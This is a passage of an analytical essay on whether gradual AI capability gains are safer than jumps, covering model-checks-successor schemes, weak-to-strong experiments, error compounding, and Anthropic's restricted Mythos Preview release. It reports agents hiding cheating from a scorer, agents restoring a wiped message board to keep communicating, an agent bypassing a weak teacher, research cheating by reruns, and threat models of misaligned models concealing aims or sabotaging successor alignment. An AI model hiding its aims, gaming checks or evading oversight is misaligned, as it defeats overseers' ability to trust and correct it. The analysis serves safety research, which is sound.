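In *Continuity Assumptions*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that developers can learn useful things from models that aren't yet dangerous. If capabilities are continuous, a model wouldn't go from being really bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. Developers could therefore keep testing for deception during training and get feedback on which alignment methods work. Kulveit also says that continuity doesn't imply safety. A commenter raised the possibility that a misaligned AI would pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it was much stronger.

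Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a similar case in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Barak expects a long sequence of models, deployed in increasingly demanding jobs, rather than a single leap from one period to another. At each point, developers only need to generalise from the models so far to the next one. For dangerous aims to stay hidden throughout, models would have to conceal them perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. An early model would also have to care about a takeover that only a later one could carry out. Barak thinks this is unlikely and expects to see increasingly large failures well before a catastrophe. People might explain those failures away, but they would have had many chances to learn from them.

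Yudkowsky replied that developers still need to generalise across the two periods, even if the change between them is continuous. Another participant in the discussion described how Barak's sequence could fail. In this scenario, misaligned models can reliably hide their aims above one level of capability, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Methods that developers learn by studying models that hide their aims badly would then have to work on models that hide them well.

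On the invented index, the first level might be 158 and the second 163. The models at 160 and 162.5 would pass every test whether or not they were aligned, so these two small steps would mainly give developers false reassurance. The participant still thought researchers could probably study hidden aims in advance, but that this could easily go badly, especially if AI progress left them very little time.

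Much therefore depends on whether misaligned AI would wait. A model with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to replace it, and that would give people a warning. The Hugging Face agents did not wait until success was guaranteed. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they looked for ways to hide evidence of cheating from the automatic scorer. Their behavior fits Barak's prediction of visible failures, but it is weaker evidence about a more capable AI that understood the advantages of patience.

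### Can developers avoid the crossing?

Some replies question whether any step has to cross the threshold. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguishes four ways AI could become able to disempower humanity. A single AI might be able to do it alone, or several by coordinating. Many AIs might also do it without coordinating if each seeks power, either within a short period or over a long one.

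Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever gaining this ability, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Kulveit favours the same goal. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* doubted the goal was realistic, since people would need defences against many kinds of attack before a hostile AI could launch them. Some defences might be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop.

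Preventing a coordinated takeover looks harder still, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, and all of them could join forces. Carlsmith proposes denying them the chance to coordinate, but the Hugging Face incident suggests this may be difficult. OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between agents in many training environments, and the agents found ways to communicate anyway. After the company accidentally wiped their message board, the agents replaced it within days. Uncoordinated power-seeking over a long period should be easier to stop, because people have time to deal with one AI before the next acts.

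Carlsmith argues that even if a first critical try is unavoidable, having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. People landed on the Moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. Anyone who claims that AI developers can't do the same has to argue for that separately. One possible argument is that AIs will actively work against attempts to understand their motives.

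By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to how much of what developers learn from earlier tries would carry over to the first critical one. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, several people pointed out that both camps accept that there may be a first critical try and that developers can learn from the tries before it. Yudkowsky's example of space probes shows that extensive preparation can still be inadequate, but it doesn't show how much would be enough for AI. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes critics who complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could falsify.

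Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. One commenter answered that models should have almost no failures on safety tests within their abilities, which would include almost never lying in their written reasoning or deleting whole codebases. Meeting that standard probably wouldn't change the commenter's overall view, but would make the optimists' case more plausible. Ten months later, model behavior in the Hugging Face incident fell far short of that standard.

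## Can each model help to check the next if the gap is small?

People don't get much better at checking AI systems while the systems improve. After enough small steps, a model will be far more capable than the people responsible for it, even if it is only slightly better than the model before. One popular plan is to let the checkers improve too:

1. People align a model that is about as good at alignment research as they are, while they can still read and understand its work.
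2. That model helps to train and examine a slightly stronger successor. It might write training examples, grade the successor's answers and put it in situations that could tempt it to misbehave.
3. If the successor passes, it does the same job for the model after it.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for the first step in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike thinks aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. If people could have solved the rest of the problem, so could that model. Anthropic says it might want its Claude models to align their stronger successors directly, once the Claude models are better at alignment research than the best human researchers.

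On the invented capability index, the model at 150 would check the one at 152.5, which would check the one at 155, and so on up to 170. Each checker would be 2.5 points behind the model it checked. After a single jump, the model at 150 would have to check one 20 points ahead of it.

A slightly weaker checker can compensate by spending more time on an answer than the stronger model spent producing it, or by working in many copies at once. This stops helping once the checker can't follow what the stronger model is doing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a contest between unequal players and found that the overseer's chance of success falls as the capability gap grows.

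### One jump or several steps in the laboratory

The closest thing to a direct test of the plan is an OpenAI experiment from December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak AI models as stand-ins for people and strong ones as stand-ins for superhuman AI. They trained a small model on a task using the correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure was

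performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (student's score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the student gets 70% after learning from the supervisor's answers but would have got 80% after learning from correct ones, the student has recovered half the gap, a result of 0.5. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

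The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the effect of the gap depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% even when the gap was enormous, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the gap was small. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, as companies do when they train chatbots, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when the gap was fairly small.

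Burns and colleagues then replaced the single large step with three smaller ones. The weakest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. This substantially improved results in chess, especially for the largest student models. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

So intermediate models helped most where a wide gap was especially harmful, as we would expect from the condition for splitting a jump. But predicting preferences is the closest of the three tasks to real alignment training, and smaller steps did not improve results on it.

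On the language tasks, a better training method helped more than intermediate models had. It rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. For the widest gap, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. Wide gaps had caused trouble partly because students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. The new method reduced this decline.

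The experiment may have been too easy because the models had learned from human writing. They had already seen people do these tasks well, so the weak supervisor only had to bring out what they knew. A superhuman model may have skills that no human has ever demonstrated. The models also had no hidden aims, so the results show how well models learn from a flawed teacher, but not how well a checker would handle a model that has such aims.

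### Newer chains and a real handover

Later results on teaching across a gap are mixed. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models. But in *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) repeated the chain test in chess with newer models and found a way to make the chain work much better.

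Their weakest teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. They trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity, how likely each of its answers was to be right, then kept only the answers with the highest estimates. About 95% of those were correct. The final student had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

| How the final student learned | Puzzles solved |
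| --- | --- |
| Directly from the weakest model | 38.1% |
| Through a chain of models | 39.1% |
| Directly, with filtered answers | 44.1% |
| Through a chain, with filtered answers | 48.2% |
| From the official solutions | 40.0% |

The chain added one point without the filter and about four with it. With the filter, it even beat training on the official solutions, partly because the filter chose more useful examples and some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves were better than the official ones. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and nobody has such solutions for how a superhuman AI should behave. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that such filters work less well on a different kind of task.

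AI systems can also look for better ways for a weaker model to teach a stronger one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's normal training system. People still had to check the agents' work, because one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer.

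The nearest thing so far to a real handover is an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, was asked to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set brought the stronger model's score to 65% on an automated audit covering ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

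That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and 65% was the best of many attempts on the same audit, so the figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning. They also didn't try the same handover with a much wider gap, so we can't tell from this result how much the small gap helped.

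They worry about failures that nobody has a test for, including some that seem too minor in a weak model to be worth measuring but become dangerous in a stronger one. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the harder failures appear only after days of work, because each experiment would then take much longer.

### Can developers keep the gaps small?

In 2026, some optimists argued that developers can avoid the large jump in capability on which classic stories of AI takeover depend. In those stories, a new system outwits everyone because it is vastly more intelligent than anything before it. They said developers could instead examine a model at regular points during training and release improvements continuously, which would be expensive but technically fairly easy. The most capable trusted models would supervise each new one, using far more computing power than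 it had. A misaligned model would be too weak to take over, so developers could catch it and try again.

The argument is that if people can align a system 1.1 times as intelligent as themselves, that system can align one 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, and so on indefinitely. After twenty-five steps, the system would be nearly eleven times as intelligent as people, if it makes sense to multiply intelligence this way.

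Critics answered that the important gap is between the strongest AI and humanity. Weaker AIs protect people only while people direct them, and an AI that can out-plan humanity can use those systems for its own purposes or shut them down and take their hardware. Even if every step is small, one of them will produce an AI that can do this. The optimists replied that the older models would be nearly as capable as the new one and would watch it suspiciously. This reply is reasonable if the older models are aligned, but the chain of checks was supposed to establish that they are.

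Another objection was that companies may not keep the gaps small even if they can. The AI Futures Project has run several war games in which mildly superhuman AIs told their companies' chief executives that they needed more time because they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The chief executives overruled them because of competition. The optimists expect real companies to be more careful when they have strong evidence of misalignment, and think safety teams should have powers that chief executives can't override.

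Someone also asked whether AI systems that do AI research might create large gaps. The answer was that an aligned model would slow down because it would refuse to hand over to a successor it couldn't check. Again, this works only as long as the chain is unbroken. One defender of the argument conceded that this kind of supervision wouldn't bring the risk of catastrophe below 1%, but thought it could plausibly keep the risk below 25%, which would still be a great deal of risk.

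### Aims that pass from one model to the next

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, worries that the chain of models checking their successors could break. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, he says current models are mostly well aligned, but that people have so far faced only the easy version of the problem because they can still check what the models do. He supports using models to do alignment research, but points out that people have to align those models first.

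In the discussion of the post, a correspondent compared the plan to mathematical induction. If model N is aligned, it can help to align model N+1, and the correspondent thought Claude 3 Opus was aligned well enough to be the first model in the series. Model N+1 is also less capable than model N for most of its training, so developers have time to give it good values before it surpasses model N. Some researchers have acted on similar optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough.

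Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. He also agreed that a single new model probably won't be able to take over the world. But a misaligned model wouldn't need to, because developers will probably use it to design its successor. If it can align the successor with its own aims instead of the developers', it can leave the takeover to a later, more capable model. Sabotaging the research might be as simple as reversing the sign of some experimental results, so the model might not need to write down any incriminating reasoning.

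The correspondent answered that developers would have plenty of time to use the previous model to examine the suspect model's research. They would probably see the sabotage in the suspect model's written reasoning or with probes, which are simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity.

Small steps make that answer more convincing. Suppose the model at 160 is the first misaligned one. With small steps, an honest model at 157.5 can examine its work before it trains another model. If the developer jumped from 150 to 160, the best honest examiner would be ten points behind. But if nobody notices the fault at 160, the models at 162.5, 165 and beyond may all inherit it, which would make each a less trustworthy examiner of the next.

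There is some evidence on both sides. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research attempts in their main experiments. Most of it consisted of rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. However, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Checks could also fail without any sabotage. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points to experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that didn't visibly express it, so a developer could read every example and see nothing wrong.

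### Do errors build up along the chain?

Mathematical induction works because its step never fails. If each handover preserves alignment with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all n handovers preserve it is 0.99^n. That is 90% for ten handovers and 61% for fifty. The 25 steps in the optimists' example would all succeed 78% of the time. For a 95% chance of preserving alignment through fifty handovers, each one would have to be about 99.9% reliable. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the real probability.

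Fewer, larger handovers would be safer only if the risk of each handover grew less than proportionally with its size, so compounding alone doesn't favour them.

The formula 0.99^n treats a single failure as permanent. Suppose instead that if a model is misaligned, there is a chance r that people or earlier models notice the problem and make its successor aligned. If a is the chance that the current model is aligned, the chance for the next is

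next a = 0.99·a + r·(1 − a)

| Chance of correcting a fault at each handover | Aligned after 10 handovers | Aligned after 50 handovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Even a modest chance of correction, r, keeps errors from accumulating. But the correction has to come before a misaligned model does irreversible damage, and r may fall as models get better at hiding their aims.

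Smaller errors can also accumulate without any model becoming clearly misaligned. If each of fifty handovers shifts a model's aims by one unit in a random direction, many of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about seven units, but if they all go the same way, the total is fifty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares training AI on AI-generated data to photocopying a photocopy, and warns that a checker trained on the same kind of data as the model it checks is likely to accept the same plausible falsehoods. A reader of Leike's essay similarly argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas one model, or a family of closely related models, may make the same mistake throughout the field.

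The model with the smallest gap to the new one is usually its immediate predecessor, which probably came from the same company and learned from much of the same data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the success of weak models at teaching stronger ones partly to differences in what the two know. A somewhat weaker checker from another company might therefore catch errors that the predecessor would miss, despite the larger gap.

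*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a chain in which no model is plotting anything. People and agents might fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would know they had failed. It would be worse if the research looked convincing but contained systematic errors that neither people nor agents could spot, because the developer would then build the next model with false confidence.

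Errors are easier to correct when something outside the chain of models can reveal them. *SAHOO* (2026) put models through up to 20 rounds of self-improvement. The models never violated the safety constraints on coding or maths tasks, where a computer can often check the answer, but violated them 170 times across 63 tasks that tested truthfulness. Fixed tests may not be enough. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that most of the strategies it simulated ended with deceptive models that scored well on alignment tests. Only the combination of evaluators that improved and tests that adapted to the models produced gains on all the measures.

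Developers can also repeat a handover. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model in several largely independent ways during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, developers look for the cause, rewind training to before the problem arose and try again. Suppose 90% of training attempts produce an aligned model and the audits catch 90% of the misaligned ones. Then about 1.1% of the models that pass will be misaligned.

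But every retry also gives a model another chance to get past the audits by luck. Anthropic thinks half a dozen or more excellent methods might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three could fail after a few. It expects the approach to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because the models might find ways around the audits that no human tester had thought of.

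## What makes a given jump safer or riskier?

Two jumps of the same size can carry very different risks, depending largely on which ability improved. If a model suddenly became much better at chess, tournament organisers would have more trouble catching cheats, but few other people would need to prepare. If it became much better at breaking into computers, criminals could use it immediately against hospitals that need weeks to update their software.

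A jump in AI research ability is harder to judge because most of its effects come later. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a one-point gain in one model's capability adds to the next generation. If it adds half a point, a ten-point jump would add five points to the next model, 2.5 to the one after, and so on, for a total gain approaching twenty points. If it adds a full point, the effect would never die out. In practice, the amount carried over could shrink over successive generations, because research also needs human judgment, data and computing power for experiments. Models might also get better at narrow research tasks, such as making training more efficient, without improving much at anything else.

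A jump is also safer when the developer knows why it happened. A gain from a much larger training run is easier to forecast, and rivals would need similar computing power to copy it. The same gain from a small change to the training method would be more worrying, because nobody would know which abilities might jump next, and a competitor who learned what the change was could perhaps copy it within weeks.

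Anthropic faced this question when Claude Mythos Preview improved more than the company's earlier models had led it to expect. If AI systems had caused the jump by speeding up Anthropic's research, more jumps might have followed soon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributed the gain to other specific factors. But the company was less confident in its overall conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

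### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave different groups access to Mythos Preview at different times, so the model is a useful test of how much access matters. Early signs during training suggested it would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, and found that it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about.

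On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the launch partners include Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security organisations in donations.

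So at first Anthropic withheld the whole model from ordinary customers, potential attackers and most of the organisations that had software to defend. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

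A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the new model, Claude Fable 5, passed risky questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. The public got most of the model's abilities nine weeks after the restricted release, while Anthropic kept restricting the most dangerous cyber skills.

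Defenders used the head start mainly to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, the model found a flaw that would let an attacker make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it.

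The model was not the only cause of these results. Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding flaws, but an attacker also has to build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Epoch AI found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but it was uncertain whether there was a jump in finding flaws. Better exploit-building could help attackers, but defenders can also use exploits to confirm that suspected flaws are real, which saves them from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be one of the model's main practical benefits.

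Attackers also benefit when each attempt costs little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that shortages of skilled people used to limit tailored attacks to valuable targets. An AI agent can try thousands of targets for almost no extra cost, so its owner can profit even if nearly all the attempts fail.

Defenders have to be much more thorough than attackers. Suppose a hospital's software has ten serious flaws, and each independently has a 90% chance of being fixed before an attacker finds it. The chance that at least one remains open is still 65%. Early access helps defenders a lot if they can repair nearly everything in time, but repairs have been much slower than discoveries.

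### What the head start bought

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software. He found that 217 flaws were marked fixed and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

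The figure of 217 is too low as a count of repairs. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches, or fixes that maintainers had released, on its dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that only 217 of these had the status "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives the dashboard total for September as 421, so maintainers had released about 208 more patches by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that only 15 more flaws had been marked "fixed" since early September. Neither the 217 nor the 629 includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

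Even the higher figure means that maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which show how the backlog grew:

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

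Between those dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived.

That estimate is probably too gloomy, because not every report describes a flaw that needs fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine. But a patch protects users only after they install it.

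People were the bottleneck at almost every stage. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to fix them. Companies with paid engineers could fix their own code much faster. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch, using the publicly available Opus 4.7. The same head start therefore helped a large software company much more than it helped the volunteers behind a small open-source project.

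VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger. The finding is decent evidence that attackers weren't using these flaws on a large scale. But Anthropic withheld the model to prevent that, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened if the company had released it to everyone in April.

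### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of head start an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she describes it as the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, so more and more people can do it. She thinks governments would do better to prepare during the buffer than to try to stop the spread forever.

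On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The number of known flaws still open when a buffer ends is roughly

flaws left = flaws reported − patches per week × weeks in the buffer

At 23 patches a week, maintainers would fix about 600 flaws in six months and 1,200 in a year, out of more than 5,000 that Anthropic has already reported. Patching twice as fast would help as much as doubling the buffer, and it is probably easier to arrange. Anthropic might have done more good by giving a larger share of its money to open-source maintainers.

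Repairs are only part of adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. In the hospital's case, police could deter attackers, engineers could patch its software, and staff could keep offline backups so they could still treat patients after a successful attack. Backups are especially useful after a jump because they work even when the attack uses a flaw that nobody knew about. Bernardi and colleagues also argue that controlling who gets a capability becomes less practical as more developers can build it.

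How long the buffer lasts depends partly on the leading developer. If a company is a year ahead, it can spend months testing its model and helping defenders and still release it first. If it is only a week ahead, a less careful rival may make the capability public before anyone has prepared. But a long lead makes people safer only if the company spends it on safety. If it spends the time training a stronger model, everyone else will have more to catch up on.

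Anthropic's lead was smaller than its forecast of 6 to 12 months might suggest. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as an early version of Mythos Preview, although the version Glasswing partners received was much stronger. Anthropic used some of the lead for defence and for thousands of hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards, including tests by the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. Even so, nine weeks wasn't long enough for open-source maintainers to fix most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found.

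### Can anyone take the capability back?

Mistakes in releasing a model are less dangerous if the developer can withdraw it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can block users, add safeguards or turn the model off. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The government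 relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic restored access (Fortune, 2026).

The withdrawal would have stopped attackers from using the models, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Anyone who had already used a model to find a flaw or write an exploit could still keep the result.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can avoid this problem by keeping a model internal, which gives staff time to test it and fix faults before attackers have access. But employees and their AI agents still use the model, often with powerful access to the company's computers. Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review, and Anthropic later discovered problems in its own safety processes while using the model internally. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was also one that OpenAI had not released.

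Secrecy can also turn several internal steps into one public jump. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before partners received the much stronger April version. If the company had released the early version first, outsiders would have seen a model close to GPT-5.5 and then a separate improvement. They would also have had more warning, but attackers would have had access sooner.

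By November, the gap between internal and public models seemed to be growing. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A few days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The longer internal models keep improving during such a pause, the larger the public jump will be when it ends.

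If companies never release their best models, outsiders may avoid that jump, but a few companies would have abilities nobody else had. Those companies could use them to speed up their own research, outcompete other businesses or influence governments, and outsiders would know little about what they could do. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic a milder form of this power, because the company decided whose software the model would help protect first.

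Companies can let selected outside groups test a model without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities. Regular access, starting with early internal versions, would let more of the people responsible for preparing society study a series of small steps, without giving attackers the model.

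## Can a series of small steps be as dangerous as a jump?

Small steps, which are supposed to make AI development safer, could fail to do so in several ways, some of which arise because the steps are small.

### Comparing each model only with the last

Suppose a company releases a new model whenever it is no more than 10% riskier than the one before. After twenty more releases, the risk could have multiplied by 1.1^20, or about 6.7. If the first model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the last could have a 0.67% chance. The company's rule would have prevented the same increase in a single release.

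The rule also gets weaker as releases become more frequent. The post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make each increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps while progressing at the same overall pace.

| Releases per year | Most the risk can grow in a year under the 10% rule |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 3.1 times |
| 52 | 142 times |

The 10% rule is invented, but AI companies do make similar comparisons. They call the result marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which could be a world without modern AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines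 in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, so the total risk could rise undetected across the industry.

One good reason to look at marginal risk is that absolute risk, the total amount, is very hard to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights adds little risk if people can already get the same capabilities cheaply elsewhere. It recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. But as the frontier advances, a model that scores 160 on a capability index might need thorough checks this year and only light ones in two years, although it could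 do all the same things. That would be sensible if society's defences had caught up by then, but a comparison with the frontier doesn't show whether they have.

Comparing each new system with existing ones can prevent risk from building up over many small steps, provided no step is allowed to increase it. Williams and colleagues describe such a rule in European transport regulation, where a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. AI companies would find that rule hard to follow, because extra capability usually brings extra danger, but they could at least compare every new system with the same baseline.

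One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for new biological and chemical weapons, is whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also has to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small steps without an analysis would therefore add up until Anthropic had to publish one.

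The same policy requires Anthropic to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models make its contribution look small. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. However, Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

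Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models have risen gradually. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called it very low but higher than for previous models. By August the rating was "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can see the rise because Anthropic rates the total risk, but they can't tell from the wording whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold.

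Small increases are also easier to miss. Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Staff still noticed that the model was better at many internal tasks. If a test can't distinguish one model from the next, comparing each model with its predecessor will keep showing no difference, but comparing it with a much older model might reveal the change.

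### Getting used to incidents

Developers can learn from small incidents what to fix, as OpenAI did from the attack on Hugging Face. But people can also come to see incidents as normal. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs well before that attack, and the tests continued.

There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger. Williams and colleagues suggest that the public may be slower to react if companies weaken their safeguards gradually than if standards collapse all at once. They also think researchers, campaigners or journalists might notice the trend, particularly if it contributes to a visible accident. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure public opinion.

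A run of models without a disaster may be more misleading than a run of minor incidents. If each of twenty releases had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all twenty without one would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. Twenty safe releases are therefore fairly weak evidence that the twenty-first is safe, even if all the models are equally risky, and weaker still if the later ones are more dangerous.

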